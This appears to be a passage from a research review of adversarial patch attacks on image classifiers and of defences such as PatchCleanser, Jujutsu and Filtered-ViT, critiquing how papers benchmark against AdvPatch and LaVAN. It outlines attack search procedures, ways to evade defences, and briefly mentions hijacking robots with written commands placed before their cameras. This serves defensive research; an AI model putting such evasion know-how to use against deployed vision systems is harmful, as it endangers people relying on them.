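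Now suppose the patch is on pixels 4 and 5. B and C both cover it and give "dog", while A gives "toaster", so this time the minority answer is wrong. PatchCleanser keeps A and adds each mask in turn. Adding A again still gives "toaster", but adding B or C gives "dog". Because these answers disagree, PatchCleanser discards "toaster" and returns the majority answer, "dog".

The guarantee needs one condition, which the defender can check on the clean picture: the classifier must answer "dog" under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. In this example there are six pairs, AA, AB, AC, BB, BC and CC. If the condition holds, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong answer, because each of the three ways it could do so is impossible:

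- **All first-round answers agree on a wrong label.** At least one mask covers the patch, which leaves the clean picture under one mask. The condition says that the classifier answers "dog" there.
- **A wrong dissenting answer survives the second round.** At least one of the second masks covers the patch, which leaves the clean picture under two masks. The classifier answers "dog" there too, so the second round can't be unanimous for a wrong label.
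- **PatchCleanser falls back on a wrong majority.** "Dog" must then be among the dissenting answers, because the mask that covers the patch produces it. Adding any second mask to that one also gives "dog", so PatchCleanser would already have returned "dog" instead of reaching the fallback.

### Accuracy and cost

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that pass such a check. These are the figures on ImageNet for one square patch anywhere in the picture:

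| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81–82% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The transformer alone classifies 84.8% of clean pictures correctly, and adding PatchCleanser lowers that by only about 1 percentage point. Part of PatchCleanser's lead over PatchGuard comes from using a newer and better network, but its ResNet version still certifies twice as many pictures as PatchGuard does against a 2% patch.

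PatchCleanser with the transformer took 672 milliseconds per picture, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. It uses 36 masks, so it runs the classifier at least 36 times, and another 36 times for every answer that differs from the majority. Using fewer masks would be faster, but each would have to be larger to cover every possible patch position. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture, the formula in the *PatchCleanser* paper gives masks 64 pixels wide if there are 36 and 128 pixels wide if there are four. Two 128-pixel masks can hide more than half the picture. The fastest setting that Xiang and colleagues highlight took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3% of pictures.

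### The patch's content stops mattering

The guarantee for a certified picture holds against AdvPatch, LaVAN and any future patch within the limits, because the proof depends only on whether a mask covers the patch. The mask sets every covered pixel to zero, so even LaVAN's network-domain patches, with values that no image file can hold, would have no effect. A stronger optimiser therefore can't lower the certified accuracy, and testing more attacks within the limits adds nothing to the guarantee.

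The guarantee also covers attackers who design a new patch for each picture and choose the worst position, which isn't possible with a universal patch. A picture that fails the check isn't necessarily vulnerable. PatchCleanser's accuracy against a 2% universal patch is therefore probably well above 62.1%.

Certified accuracy depends on the size, shape and number of patches. LaVAN's patch only just fits the setting for patches covering 2% of the picture. AdvPatch needs to cover about 10%. Its disc would be 80 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, so the defender would have to prepare for an 80-by-80 square. The published figures on either side of that size are 46.1% certified accuracy for a 64-pixel square and 20.5% for a 112-pixel one. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1% of the area, rather than only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on 500 pictures. Certified accuracy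 was 45.8% for two 1% squares and 63.2% for a single 2% square.

The defender has to choose these limits in advance, and the proof doesn't cover larger patches. Checking a picture also requires knowing its correct label, so the certified accuracy predicts how often the defence will hold in use but doesn't identify which new pictures are safe.

### AdvPatch and LaVAN against six defences

Dutta and Zhang also tried their 14% "toaster" patches against six uncertified defences on ResNet-50. The attacker had full access to ResNet-50 but made the patches without taking the defences into account. The table gives the targeted success rate that remained, with IAP, their own nearly invisible patch, in the last column:

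| Defence | How it works | AdvPatch | LaVAN | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Jujutsu | Tests the suspicious region on other pictures, then repaints it | 0.0% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 2.7% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | Paints over clusters of large gradients | 1.4% | 54.0% | 89.8% |
| DiffPAD | Locates and repaints the patch with an image generator | 33.2% | 39.8% | 98.6% |
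| DIFFender | The same, guided by text | 35.5% | 53.2% | 99.8% |
| Jedi | Looks for regions of high entropy, then repaints them | 46.8% | 50.9% | 78.6% |

These rates count only "toaster" answers. A defence that turns "toaster" into another wrong label scores as well as one that restores the right label, so 0.0% doesn't mean the classifier was always correct.

LaVAN did better than AdvPatch against every defence, but several of the gaps are small. If the test used the same 1,000 photographs as the main experiment, chance could move each rate near 50% by about 3 percentage points, so the two patches are about equal against Jedi. The gap against watermarking is far too large to be due to chance.

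All six defences have to find the patch first, and they look for different signs. Watermarking works only when the classifier's gradients are concentrated on the patch, which they rarely were when Karmon and colleagues repaired pictures attacked with LaVAN. That may be why LaVAN got past watermarking so often in Dutta and Zhang's tests, though they don't explain the gap. LaVAN doesn't always get past watermarking, which worked well against it when Naseer and colleagues used smaller patches and a different network.

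Jujutsu stopped both patches, and its design suggests why. It averages a gradient map over neighbouring pixels, so that a dense cluster counts for more than one stray peak, and draws a box around the highest point. It then pastes the contents of the box onto two other pictures, in the places that matter least to the classifier. If both pictures get the same label as the original picture, Jujutsu treats the box as a patch, hides it, and uses an image generator to fill the gap. If the repaired picture still gets the original label, it no longer treats the box as a patch.

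Chen and colleagues tested their defence, Jujutsu, on ImageNet with patches covering 5% to 7% of the picture. It caught 96.9% of attacks, restored the correct label in 77.5%, and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean pictures.

Jujutsu stops LaVAN even though LaVAN's image-specific patches work in another photograph only if a border of the original image is moved with them. Jujutsu's box covers about 20% of the picture and the patch covers 14%, so the box would usually include some of that border. Patches this large may also have been less fragile.

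IAP seems to get past both stages of Jujutsu. The hottest point of a heat map often lies outside an IAP patch, so a defence that starts from such a map will often examine the wrong region. This alone can't explain why IAP beat Jujutsu 99.8% of the time. IAP patches are also designed for one place in one picture, and probably have little effect when the second stage pastes them into another.

Attackers have designed other patches to evade particular defences, usually by making the patch less conspicuous or by adding the defence to the loss.

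### Several patches at once

Most of these defences look for a single patch. Khanal and colleagues designed Filtered-ViT for several, and tested it with LaVAN patches in up to four corners of the picture. Filtered-ViT first applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with a colour typical of its neighbours, so a lone white pixel among grey ones turns grey. The filter combines windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and gives more weight to neighbours that are closer and more similar in colour. A vision transformer then classifies many copies of the picture, each with only a small part visible, and each result counts as one vote. A small patch appears in only some of the copies, so it can change only some of the votes.

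The table compares Filtered-ViT with Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defence that uses the voting without the filter:

| Patches | Filtered-ViT, clean | Filtered-ViT, robust | Smoothed-ViT, clean | Smoothed-ViT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 85.1% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 43.8% |
| Four of 1% | 79.8% | 46.3% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| One of 4% | 67.5% | 36.7% | 64.7% | 35.3% |

A correct answer counts as "robust" here only if the true class wins the vote by a wide enough margin. The clean figures are harder to interpret because they fall by more than 17 percentage points as the patches change, even though Khanal and colleagues define them as accuracy on pictures without patches. Either the settings changed from row to row or the figures measure something else.

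The filter helped a great deal against four small patches but hardly at all against one large one. Its 7-pixel window reaches only 3 pixels in each direction, so in the middle of a patch 45 pixels wide, the window contains only patch pixels. The filter can blur fine detail there but can't bring in any of the original photograph. An attacker who knew about the filter could build the patch from blocks of colour wider than the window. Khanal and colleagues haven't yet tested Filtered-ViT against an attack designed around its filter, the kind of attack that defeated local gradient smoothing and watermarking.

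## Why are newer attacks compared with these two, and what do the comparisons prove?

Researchers who propose a new attack often use AdvPatch, LaVAN or both as a baseline, an older method that the new one should beat. Researchers also still use both to test defenses. Khanal and colleagues tested Filtered-ViT, published in November 2025, with LaVAN, which dates from January 2018. In 2026, Kumar and Agarwal tested patch detection methods on the ten patches that Pintor and colleagues had made with AdvPatch's method for ImageNet-Patch.

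Some papers explain their choice of patch attacks. Khanal and colleagues wanted an attack that works with very small patches and allows several at once, and they credit LaVAN with causing misclassification with a patch covering only 1% of the picture. Doan and colleagues, whose flower patches are called TnTs, chose LaVAN because it had the smallest successful patches, and AdvPatch because its method works at any size and includes a disguised version, the closest earlier attempt at what they were doing. *DefensiveDR* (2023), which presents a defence, uses the pair because they are well known. *CHAI* (2025), which hijacks robots and drones by putting written commands in front of their cameras, includes a universal patch of its own because patch attacks are popular.

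The other reasons are inferences. Sharma and colleagues credit AdvPatch as the first patch attack made by training. Both methods are short enough to re-implement in an afternoon, and AdvPatch also has official public code and a version in a standard library. The two also mark the ends of a range, from LaVAN's small digital patch to AdvPatch's large printable one. In a table of attack features by Pintor and colleagues, AdvPatch trains on several models and varies position, size and rotation, while LaVAN trains on one model and varies only position. Researchers can therefore present a new attack as sturdier than LaVAN or smaller than AdvPatch. Habit probably matters as well, since a researcher who leaves out the usual baselines has to explain why.

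None of these reasons implies that AdvPatch and LaVAN are the strongest attacks available.

### Confusing names and descriptions

Brown and colleagues called their paper *Adversarial Patch*, which is also the name for the whole class of attack, so later researchers gave this particular attack several other names. Doan and colleagues call the plain version "Noisy AdvPatch" and the tie-dye version "Disguise AdvPatch". Dutta and Zhang use "Google Patch", after the employer of Brown and colleagues. *DefensiveDR* and *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) use "GoogleAp", sometimes misspelt "GoogelAp".

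In object detection, "AdvPatch" often means a different patch, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made in 2019 to hide people from a detector. A low score for "AdvPatch" in a table of person detectors is therefore not evidence about Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker. The label can mislead in work on classifiers too. Doan and colleagues label a table column "Adversarial Patch", but the patches in it come from the code of two defence papers, not from Brown and colleagues.

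Later papers still use the name LaVAN but describe the attack differently. Dutta and Zhang write that Brown and colleagues introduced universal patches and that Karmon and colleagues extended them to image-specific attacks with LaVAN. Doan and colleagues, *Anomaly Unveiled* and *DefensiveDR* all describe LaVAN as universal. The LaVAN paper contains both kinds of experiment, so each description fits part of it.

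Other descriptions are wrong, or right about only one kind of patch:

- Khanal and colleagues list LaVAN among attacks that are physically realisable and need no access to the model. Karmon and colleagues attempted no physical attack, and they used the model's gradients.
- They also write that LaVAN patches, unlike AdvPatch, need not overlap the main object. The toaster sticker lay beside the banana.
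- Doan and colleagues warn that LaVAN can fail when the patch shifts slightly. That happened to the image-specific patches, while the universal ones worked in most positions.
- *Anomaly Unveiled* and *DefensiveDR* credit random placement with improving the patch's ability to transfer. In the LaVAN paper, this means transfer to other pictures and positions. Karmon and colleagues never tested another model.

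The first disagreement matters most for comparisons. Fooling a classifier is much easier with a patch computed for one picture than with a patch meant for every picture, so "LaVAN" can be a strong baseline or a weaker one depending on which half of the paper a researcher follows.

### TnT: searching among flowers

Doan and colleagues wanted a universal patch that looks like an ordinary object. They began with a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained it on 945 photographs of flowers collected with a web crawler. After training, the generator turns any list of 128 random numbers into a picture of a flower.

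The search for a patch then runs as follows:

1. The program draws 128 random numbers, generates a flower from them and removes the background.
2. It pastes the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs and runs the classifier.
3. It calculates a loss that falls as the target class becomes more likely and the original class less likely.
4. It traces the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the 128 numbers, and moves each number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss.
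5. After 20 such steps it starts again from new numbers, unless the flower already fools enough of the batch. In that case it tests the flower on a larger set and keeps it if it passes.

AdvPatch adjusts pixels directly, so it can freely set each of the 12,288 colour values in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. TnT can adjust only 128 numbers, and nearly every setting of them produces a flower. This keeps the patch natural-looking but leaves far fewer patterns to search, so the flowers have to cover 10% to 20% of the picture.

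Patches of that size work well. Doan and colleagues found four example patches using 100 photographs and tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with targeted success rates of 94.1% to 95.1%. The success rate of one patch, aimed at "conch", stayed between 91.8% and 96.5% across nine positions. Ordinary flower pictures covering about 20% of the image raised the classifier's error rate only from 21.1% to 30.5% on 1,000 photographs, so hiding part of the scene can't explain the result.

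The choice of targets may have helped, since a flower presumably starts out closer to an artichoke than to a toaster. The targets in three of the four examples are custard apple, artichoke and pineapple. Doan and colleagues say they chose targets at random, but three edible plants would be an unusual draw from 1,000 classes.

On VGG-16, at several patch sizes, the flower patches (TnTs) did about as well as the plain AdvPatch and much better than the disguised one. The disguised version is the right comparison because it also tries to conceal the patch's purpose. Doan and colleagues then asked 250 people which patches looked natural. The flowers received 90% of the possible votes, AdvPatch 12% and LaVAN 0.4%. In a second survey of 250 people, real flower photographs scored 97.2% and TnTs 89.6%. The participants judged the patches without a scene around them. A flower on a stop sign might look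 less natural, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers will look out of place in some settings.

### Where the 44-point lead comes from

The abstractly impressive number in the TnT paper, a lead of up to 44% over earlier attacks with patches covering 2% of the picture, doesn't belong to the flowers. Doan and colleagues got it from a second algorithm, which adjusts the generator itself instead of its 128 inputs. The generator then forgets how to draw flowers and produces noise-like patches similar to LaVAN's. They compared these with LaVAN on Inception v3, using the same 14 target classes:

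| What counts as success | LaVAN | Noise-like patches | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 72.9% | 44.6 points |
| Target class as the top answer | 74.1% | 98.1% | 24.0 points |

Doan and colleagues label the second row as confidence below 0.9, but LaVAN's 74.1% counts every picture in which the classifier ranked the target first, regardless of confidence. The headline lead therefore depends on a high confidence threshold. For a system that acts only on the classifier's top answer, the lead is 24 points, which is still large because the failure rate drops from about 26% to 2%.

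This comparison is better than most because both kinds of patch are universal and were tested on the same network, with the same targets, covering the same share of the picture in the same corner. The LaVAN figures are the ones Karmon and colleagues published for valid pixel values, so a badly run replication could not have weakened the baseline.

The remaining difference, which could be important, is where the patches were placed during training. Karmon and colleagues trained each patch at random positions and then tested it in the bottom right corner. Doan and colleagues describe a search that keeps the patch in the bottom right corner, where they also test it. In Fendley and colleagues' tests, training a patch for background positions added 32 points to its success there for one target, more than the whole 24-point lead. The flowers kept working in other positions, but they were at least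 five times larger than the 2% patches, for which Doan and colleagues report no such test.

The difference in test photographs is a smaller worry. LaVAN was tested on photographs that weren't used to make its patch. If Doan and colleagues reused the photographs from their search, their rate would be too high, but only slightly, because the flower patches lost less than 2 points when tested on all 50,000 photographs instead of the 100 used in the search.

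Doan and colleagues also compared TnT with LaVAN on networks trained to resist patches, using CIFAR-10 pictures and patches that covered about 12% of each picture. One network classified 84.6% of pictures correctly under LaVAN but only 13.8% under TnT. It had been trained on noise-like patches of the same size, so LaVAN was close to the attack it had been trained to resist. Doan and colleagues give much the same explanation. The result is good evidence that the protection from this training doesn't extend to TnT's flower patches, but weak evidence that TnT is the stronger attack on a network without such training.

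### GDPA: a new patch and position for each picture

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, gave up universality. They trained a network that takes in a photograph and produces both a patch for it and a position, in a single pass. Once trained, this network attacked 470 photographs of faces in 2.8 seconds, while an earlier attack that searches for a position and then optimises the patch took between 129 and 249 seconds. (They didn't time LaVAN.)

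They compared GDPA with LaVAN at four sizes. For ImageNet they attacked VGG19 with the target "tench", a fish that happens to be the first class on the list. The faces belong to ten people, and the target is again the first. These are targeted success rates:

| Pictures | Attack | 1% of picture | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LaVAN | 86.3% | 93.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | GDPA, random positions | 79.3% | 87.0% | 96.6% | 99.8% |
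| ImageNet | GDPA, chosen positions | 89.3% | 94.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Faces | LaVAN | 37.8% | 57.9% | 67.2% | 94.6% |
| Faces | GDPA, random positions | 43.9% | 71.7% | 88.3% | 97.9% |
| Faces | GDPA, chosen positions | 50.5% | 83.4% | 95.5% | 99.8% |

On ImageNet, GDPA leads LaVAN by 3 points at the smallest patch size, but the lead disappears by the 5% size. The middle rows show that with random positions, GDPA did worse than LaVAN at every size up to 5%, so its advantage on ImageNet comes from choosing where to put the patch, not from designing a better one.

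GDPA's results are more favourable on faces. At 2% of the picture it leads by 25.5 points, and it keeps more than half of that lead with random positions. But Li and Ji ran LaVAN for only 50 steps, while Karmon and colleagues had allowed up to 10,000 for a single picture. The short run evidently did little harm on ImageNet, but a longer one might have closed part of the gap on faces. Fifty steps would also be very few for making a universal patch, so Li and Ji probably ran LaVAN on each picture separately, although they describe it as an attack that carries over from one image to another.

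The same paper also reports LaVAN results from a test of defences. In that test, LaVAN patches covering 1% of the picture lowered an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.6% to 41.4%, a loss of 46% of its correct answers. In the attack comparison, LaVAN's untargeted success rate at that size is 89.2%. At 2% of the picture, the defence test gives the higher figure, 99% against 92.8%. Li and Ji may have used a different network in the defence test, because the VGG19 they describe has a clean accuracy of 72.4%, not 76.6%. Either way, their two sets of LaVAN results differ by far more than GDPA's lead over LaVAN on ImageNet.

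### IAP: as successful as the baselines, but harder to see

IAP, by Dutta and Zhang, is also image-specific. It looks for a region that the classifier uses as evidence for the correct class and whose texture is busy enough to hide changes. It adjusts the existing pixels towards the target class, with a penalty for changes that people would notice. It shifts all three colour channels of a pixel together, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour. It stops when the classifier gives the target class 90% confidence.

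Dutta and Zhang compared it with four attacks on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The target was "toaster", and the patches covered 14% of the picture. MPGD is an image-specific attack that can change pixels only inside the patch, and by at most 16/255. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, for the patch area on ResNet-50. A score of 0 means no difference.

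| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin Tiny | Swin Base | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 99.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.74 |
| LaVAN | 100% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.78 |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 89.2% | 83.7% | 85.1% | 0.57 |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 70.5% | 0.24 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.12 |

AdvPatch or LaVAN had the highest success rate on each of the four networks, but most of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. On ResNet-50, AdvPatch failed on 9 photographs and IAP on 5, a difference that chance alone would often produce. LaVAN's 93.6% on VGG16 is a real shortfall, but AdvPatch succeeded on every photograph there. On faces, IAP averaged 94.5% across three targets on ResNet-50, compared with 97.7% for AdvPatch and 99.0% for LaVAN.

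GDPA's scores are low because Dutta and Zhang made its patches partly transparent, with a visibility of 0.4. Li and Ji had found that large patches come close to their best results only at a visibility of about 0.6 or higher, and their fully visible patches reached 99.9% on ImageNet at a smaller size.

IAP's advantage over AdvPatch and LaVAN is that its patches are much less visible. But a universal patch can't match its surroundings, because it has to work in pictures that its maker has never seen. AdvPatch was therefore never designed to resemble the pixels it covers, which makes it a poor baseline for visibility. MPGD is a fairer one, because it also makes a faint patch for each picture, and IAP still does better, with roughly half MPGD's score. Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of pictures to 28 people with a background in machine learning, who picked out the altered picture 94.5% of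 the time with MPGD and 4.2% of the time with IAP. This result supports the claim of invisibility better than any comparison with AdvPatch or LaVAN could.

### A comparison in which AdvPatch almost always fails

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports very different figures for the same baselines. Its attack uses a network to redraw a starting patch so that it favours the target class, then pastes it where a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 is highest. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, covering 8% of the image, the paper reports targeted success rates of 11.3% for AdvPatch, 77.5% for LaVAN and 99.98% for its own method.

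The AdvPatch rate of about 11% seems too low for a white-box attack, which is how Kazoom and colleagues list it. The University of Amsterdam tutorial used patches of the same size and reached 96% to 99% on ResNet-34 for five targets. The rate looks much more like a transfer result, since the ImageNet-Patch patches reached 2% to 11% when transferred to ordinary networks. Kazoom and colleagues may have used a patch made for another model, though their description doesn't confirm this.

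Patch position also complicates the comparison. On ResNet-50, the new attack's patches produced the target class 99.3% of the time at the hottest point of the map but only 5.6% of the time at random positions. AdvPatch trains its patches for random positions. If its 11.3% was measured at random positions, AdvPatch did better than the new attack under the same conditions.

The metrics are also inconsistent. The main text defines the attack success rate as the share of pictures given the target label, while the appendix defines it as the share given any wrong label. The new method's targeted rate, 99.98%, is higher than its overall rate, 99.83%. Under the appendix's definitions, that can happen only with pictures that already show the target class, and these make up 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set, too few to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that the row mixes two networks, since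 the breakdown by network gives 99.83% as the overall rate for Swin-B/16 and 99.98% as the targeted rate for ViT-B/16. Kazoom and colleagues' results show that position matters enormously for their patches, but the results shouldn't count as evidence about the strength of AdvPatch.

### The baselines on one scale

These comparisons use patches of very different sizes, so the table converts each patch's area to a square on a picture 224 pixels wide. All the success rates are for targeted attacks.

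| Share of picture | Width of square | AdvPatch's method | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 pixels | 64% on average in the Amsterdam tutorial | 74.1% in the original paper; 93.8% as run by Li and Ji |
| 5% | 50 pixels | 26–61% for ImageNet-Patch, on the networks used to make it | 99.7% as run by Li and Ji |
| 8% | 64 pixels | 96–99% in the Amsterdam tutorial; 11.3% as run by Kazoom and colleagues | 77.5% as run by Kazoom and colleagues |
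| 10% | 71 pixels | About 90% in the original paper, as Karmon and colleagues read its curves | 99.8% as run by Li and Ji |
| 14% | 84 pixels | 97.9–100% as run by Dutta and Zhang | 93.6–100% as run by Dutta and Zhang |

Success rates don't rise steadily with patch size in either column, even though a larger patch should work better. At 8%, the rates for AdvPatch differ by more than 80 percentage points depending on who ran it. The networks, targets and positions vary from cell to cell, so the table doesn't support a ranking. It does show that a baseline has no single success rate for newer attacks to beat.

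The bottom row has the opposite problem because both baselines succeed almost every time when the patch covers 14% of the picture, seven times the area of a LaVAN patch. An attack that could do the same job with a quarter of the area would get the same 99% or 100%, so this row would barely reflect the improvement.

Differences in success rate reappear when the patches are smaller. IAP's success rate on Swin Base falls from 99.4% when the patch covers 14% of the picture to 72.2% when it covers 2%. Dutta and Zhang also compared the attacks at other sizes, and report that IAP matched or beat the others at each. Those results are better evidence on success rates than their main table.

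Another solution is to compare how much area each attack needs to reach a fixed success rate. In Li and Ji's ImageNet results, LaVAN's success rate rises from 86.3% with a patch covering 1% of the picture to 93.8% with one covering 2%. Assuming a straight line between those points, LaVAN reaches 90% at about 1.5%. GDPA reaches 90% at about 1.1%, so it needs roughly a quarter less area. The results for 10% patches don't show this difference, because the two attacks are only 0.1 points apart at that size.

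### Other ways to tilt a comparison

Some attacks use one universal patch and others make a patch for each picture, a difference that is harder to spot than patch size. The universal patch is at a disadvantage in such a comparison, as AdvPatch presumably is against IAP and GDPA. If a new image-specific attack scores 3 points higher than a universal one, that doesn't show a better method, and may even be a poor result given how much easier its task is. A win for the universal patch would be stronger evidence, for example if the TnT flowers had beaten an image-specific LaVAN patch of equal size.

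Fendley and colleagues' tests of 100 classes showed that the target class can affect a result more than the choice of attack does. Dutta and Zhang's main ImageNet results use one target class, with "baseball" and "iron" added for IAP on ResNet-50. Li and Ji also used one. Taking the first class on the list prevents a researcher from picking a favourable target, but it can't show how well an attack works on a typical class. Doan and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison with LaVAN by using all 14 of LaVAN's targets.

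An attack's settings are harder for readers to check. Pintor and colleagues warn that patch attacks need careful tuning, and that a badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is. A badly tuned baseline also makes a rival attack look better, and researchers naturally spend far more time on their new method than on the baseline. Step size, number of steps and stopping rule all affect the result, as do coding mistakes. LaVAN's update rule was printed with the wrong sign, so anyone who copied it exactly would get a baseline that doesn't work.

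To make the comparison fair, Hu and colleagues, who attacked infrared vision-language models in 2026, rebuilt the earlier attacks so that every baseline used the same region of the picture, the same loss and the same test. A lead therefore can't come from a larger patch area or an easier metric. But these changes also remove much of what defines each attack. AdvPatch and LaVAN differ mainly in their loss and in what they vary during training, so after the same adjustments they would be nearly the same method. Such a test can show that one way of drawing a patch beats another, but not that a new attack beats AdvPatch as Brown and colleagues designed it.

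### What a claim of improvement needs

The first step in showing that a new universal patch beats LaVAN is to run LaVAN under its original conditions (valid pixel values, a patch covering 2% of the picture, Inception v3 and the same 14 targets) and check that the top-answer rate is near 74%. If the rate is 40%, the baseline is broken and any lead over it is meaningless. A much higher rate is also useful, because it means the published figure is too easy to beat.

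For a fair comparison, both attacks need the same photographs, the same network, the same patch positions during both training and testing, and similar tuning effort. The test photographs must not have been used to train either patch. Results should cover several patch sizes, including some where the baseline fails fairly often, with separate counts of how often the classifier gives any wrong answer, gives the target, and gives the target with high confidence. They should also include the number of photographs and how much the results vary across target classes, because a 2-point lead on 100 photographs and one target could easily disappear with another sample.

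If a new attack changes several things at once, the researcher should also test each change separately. Li and Ji did this by running GDPA with random positions. Its lead on ImageNet came from placement, which readers could not have known without that test.

An attack may also be better in ways that success rates don't measure, such as being harder to notice, quicker to compute or easier to print. Its success rate then only has to be about equal, and the claimed advantage has to be tested against another attack designed to have it. Dutta and Zhang's survey meets that standard for invisibility. For success rates, Doan and colleagues' comparison with LaVAN comes closest to that standard, and adding a LaVAN patch trained in the corner where they tested LaVAN would improve it most.
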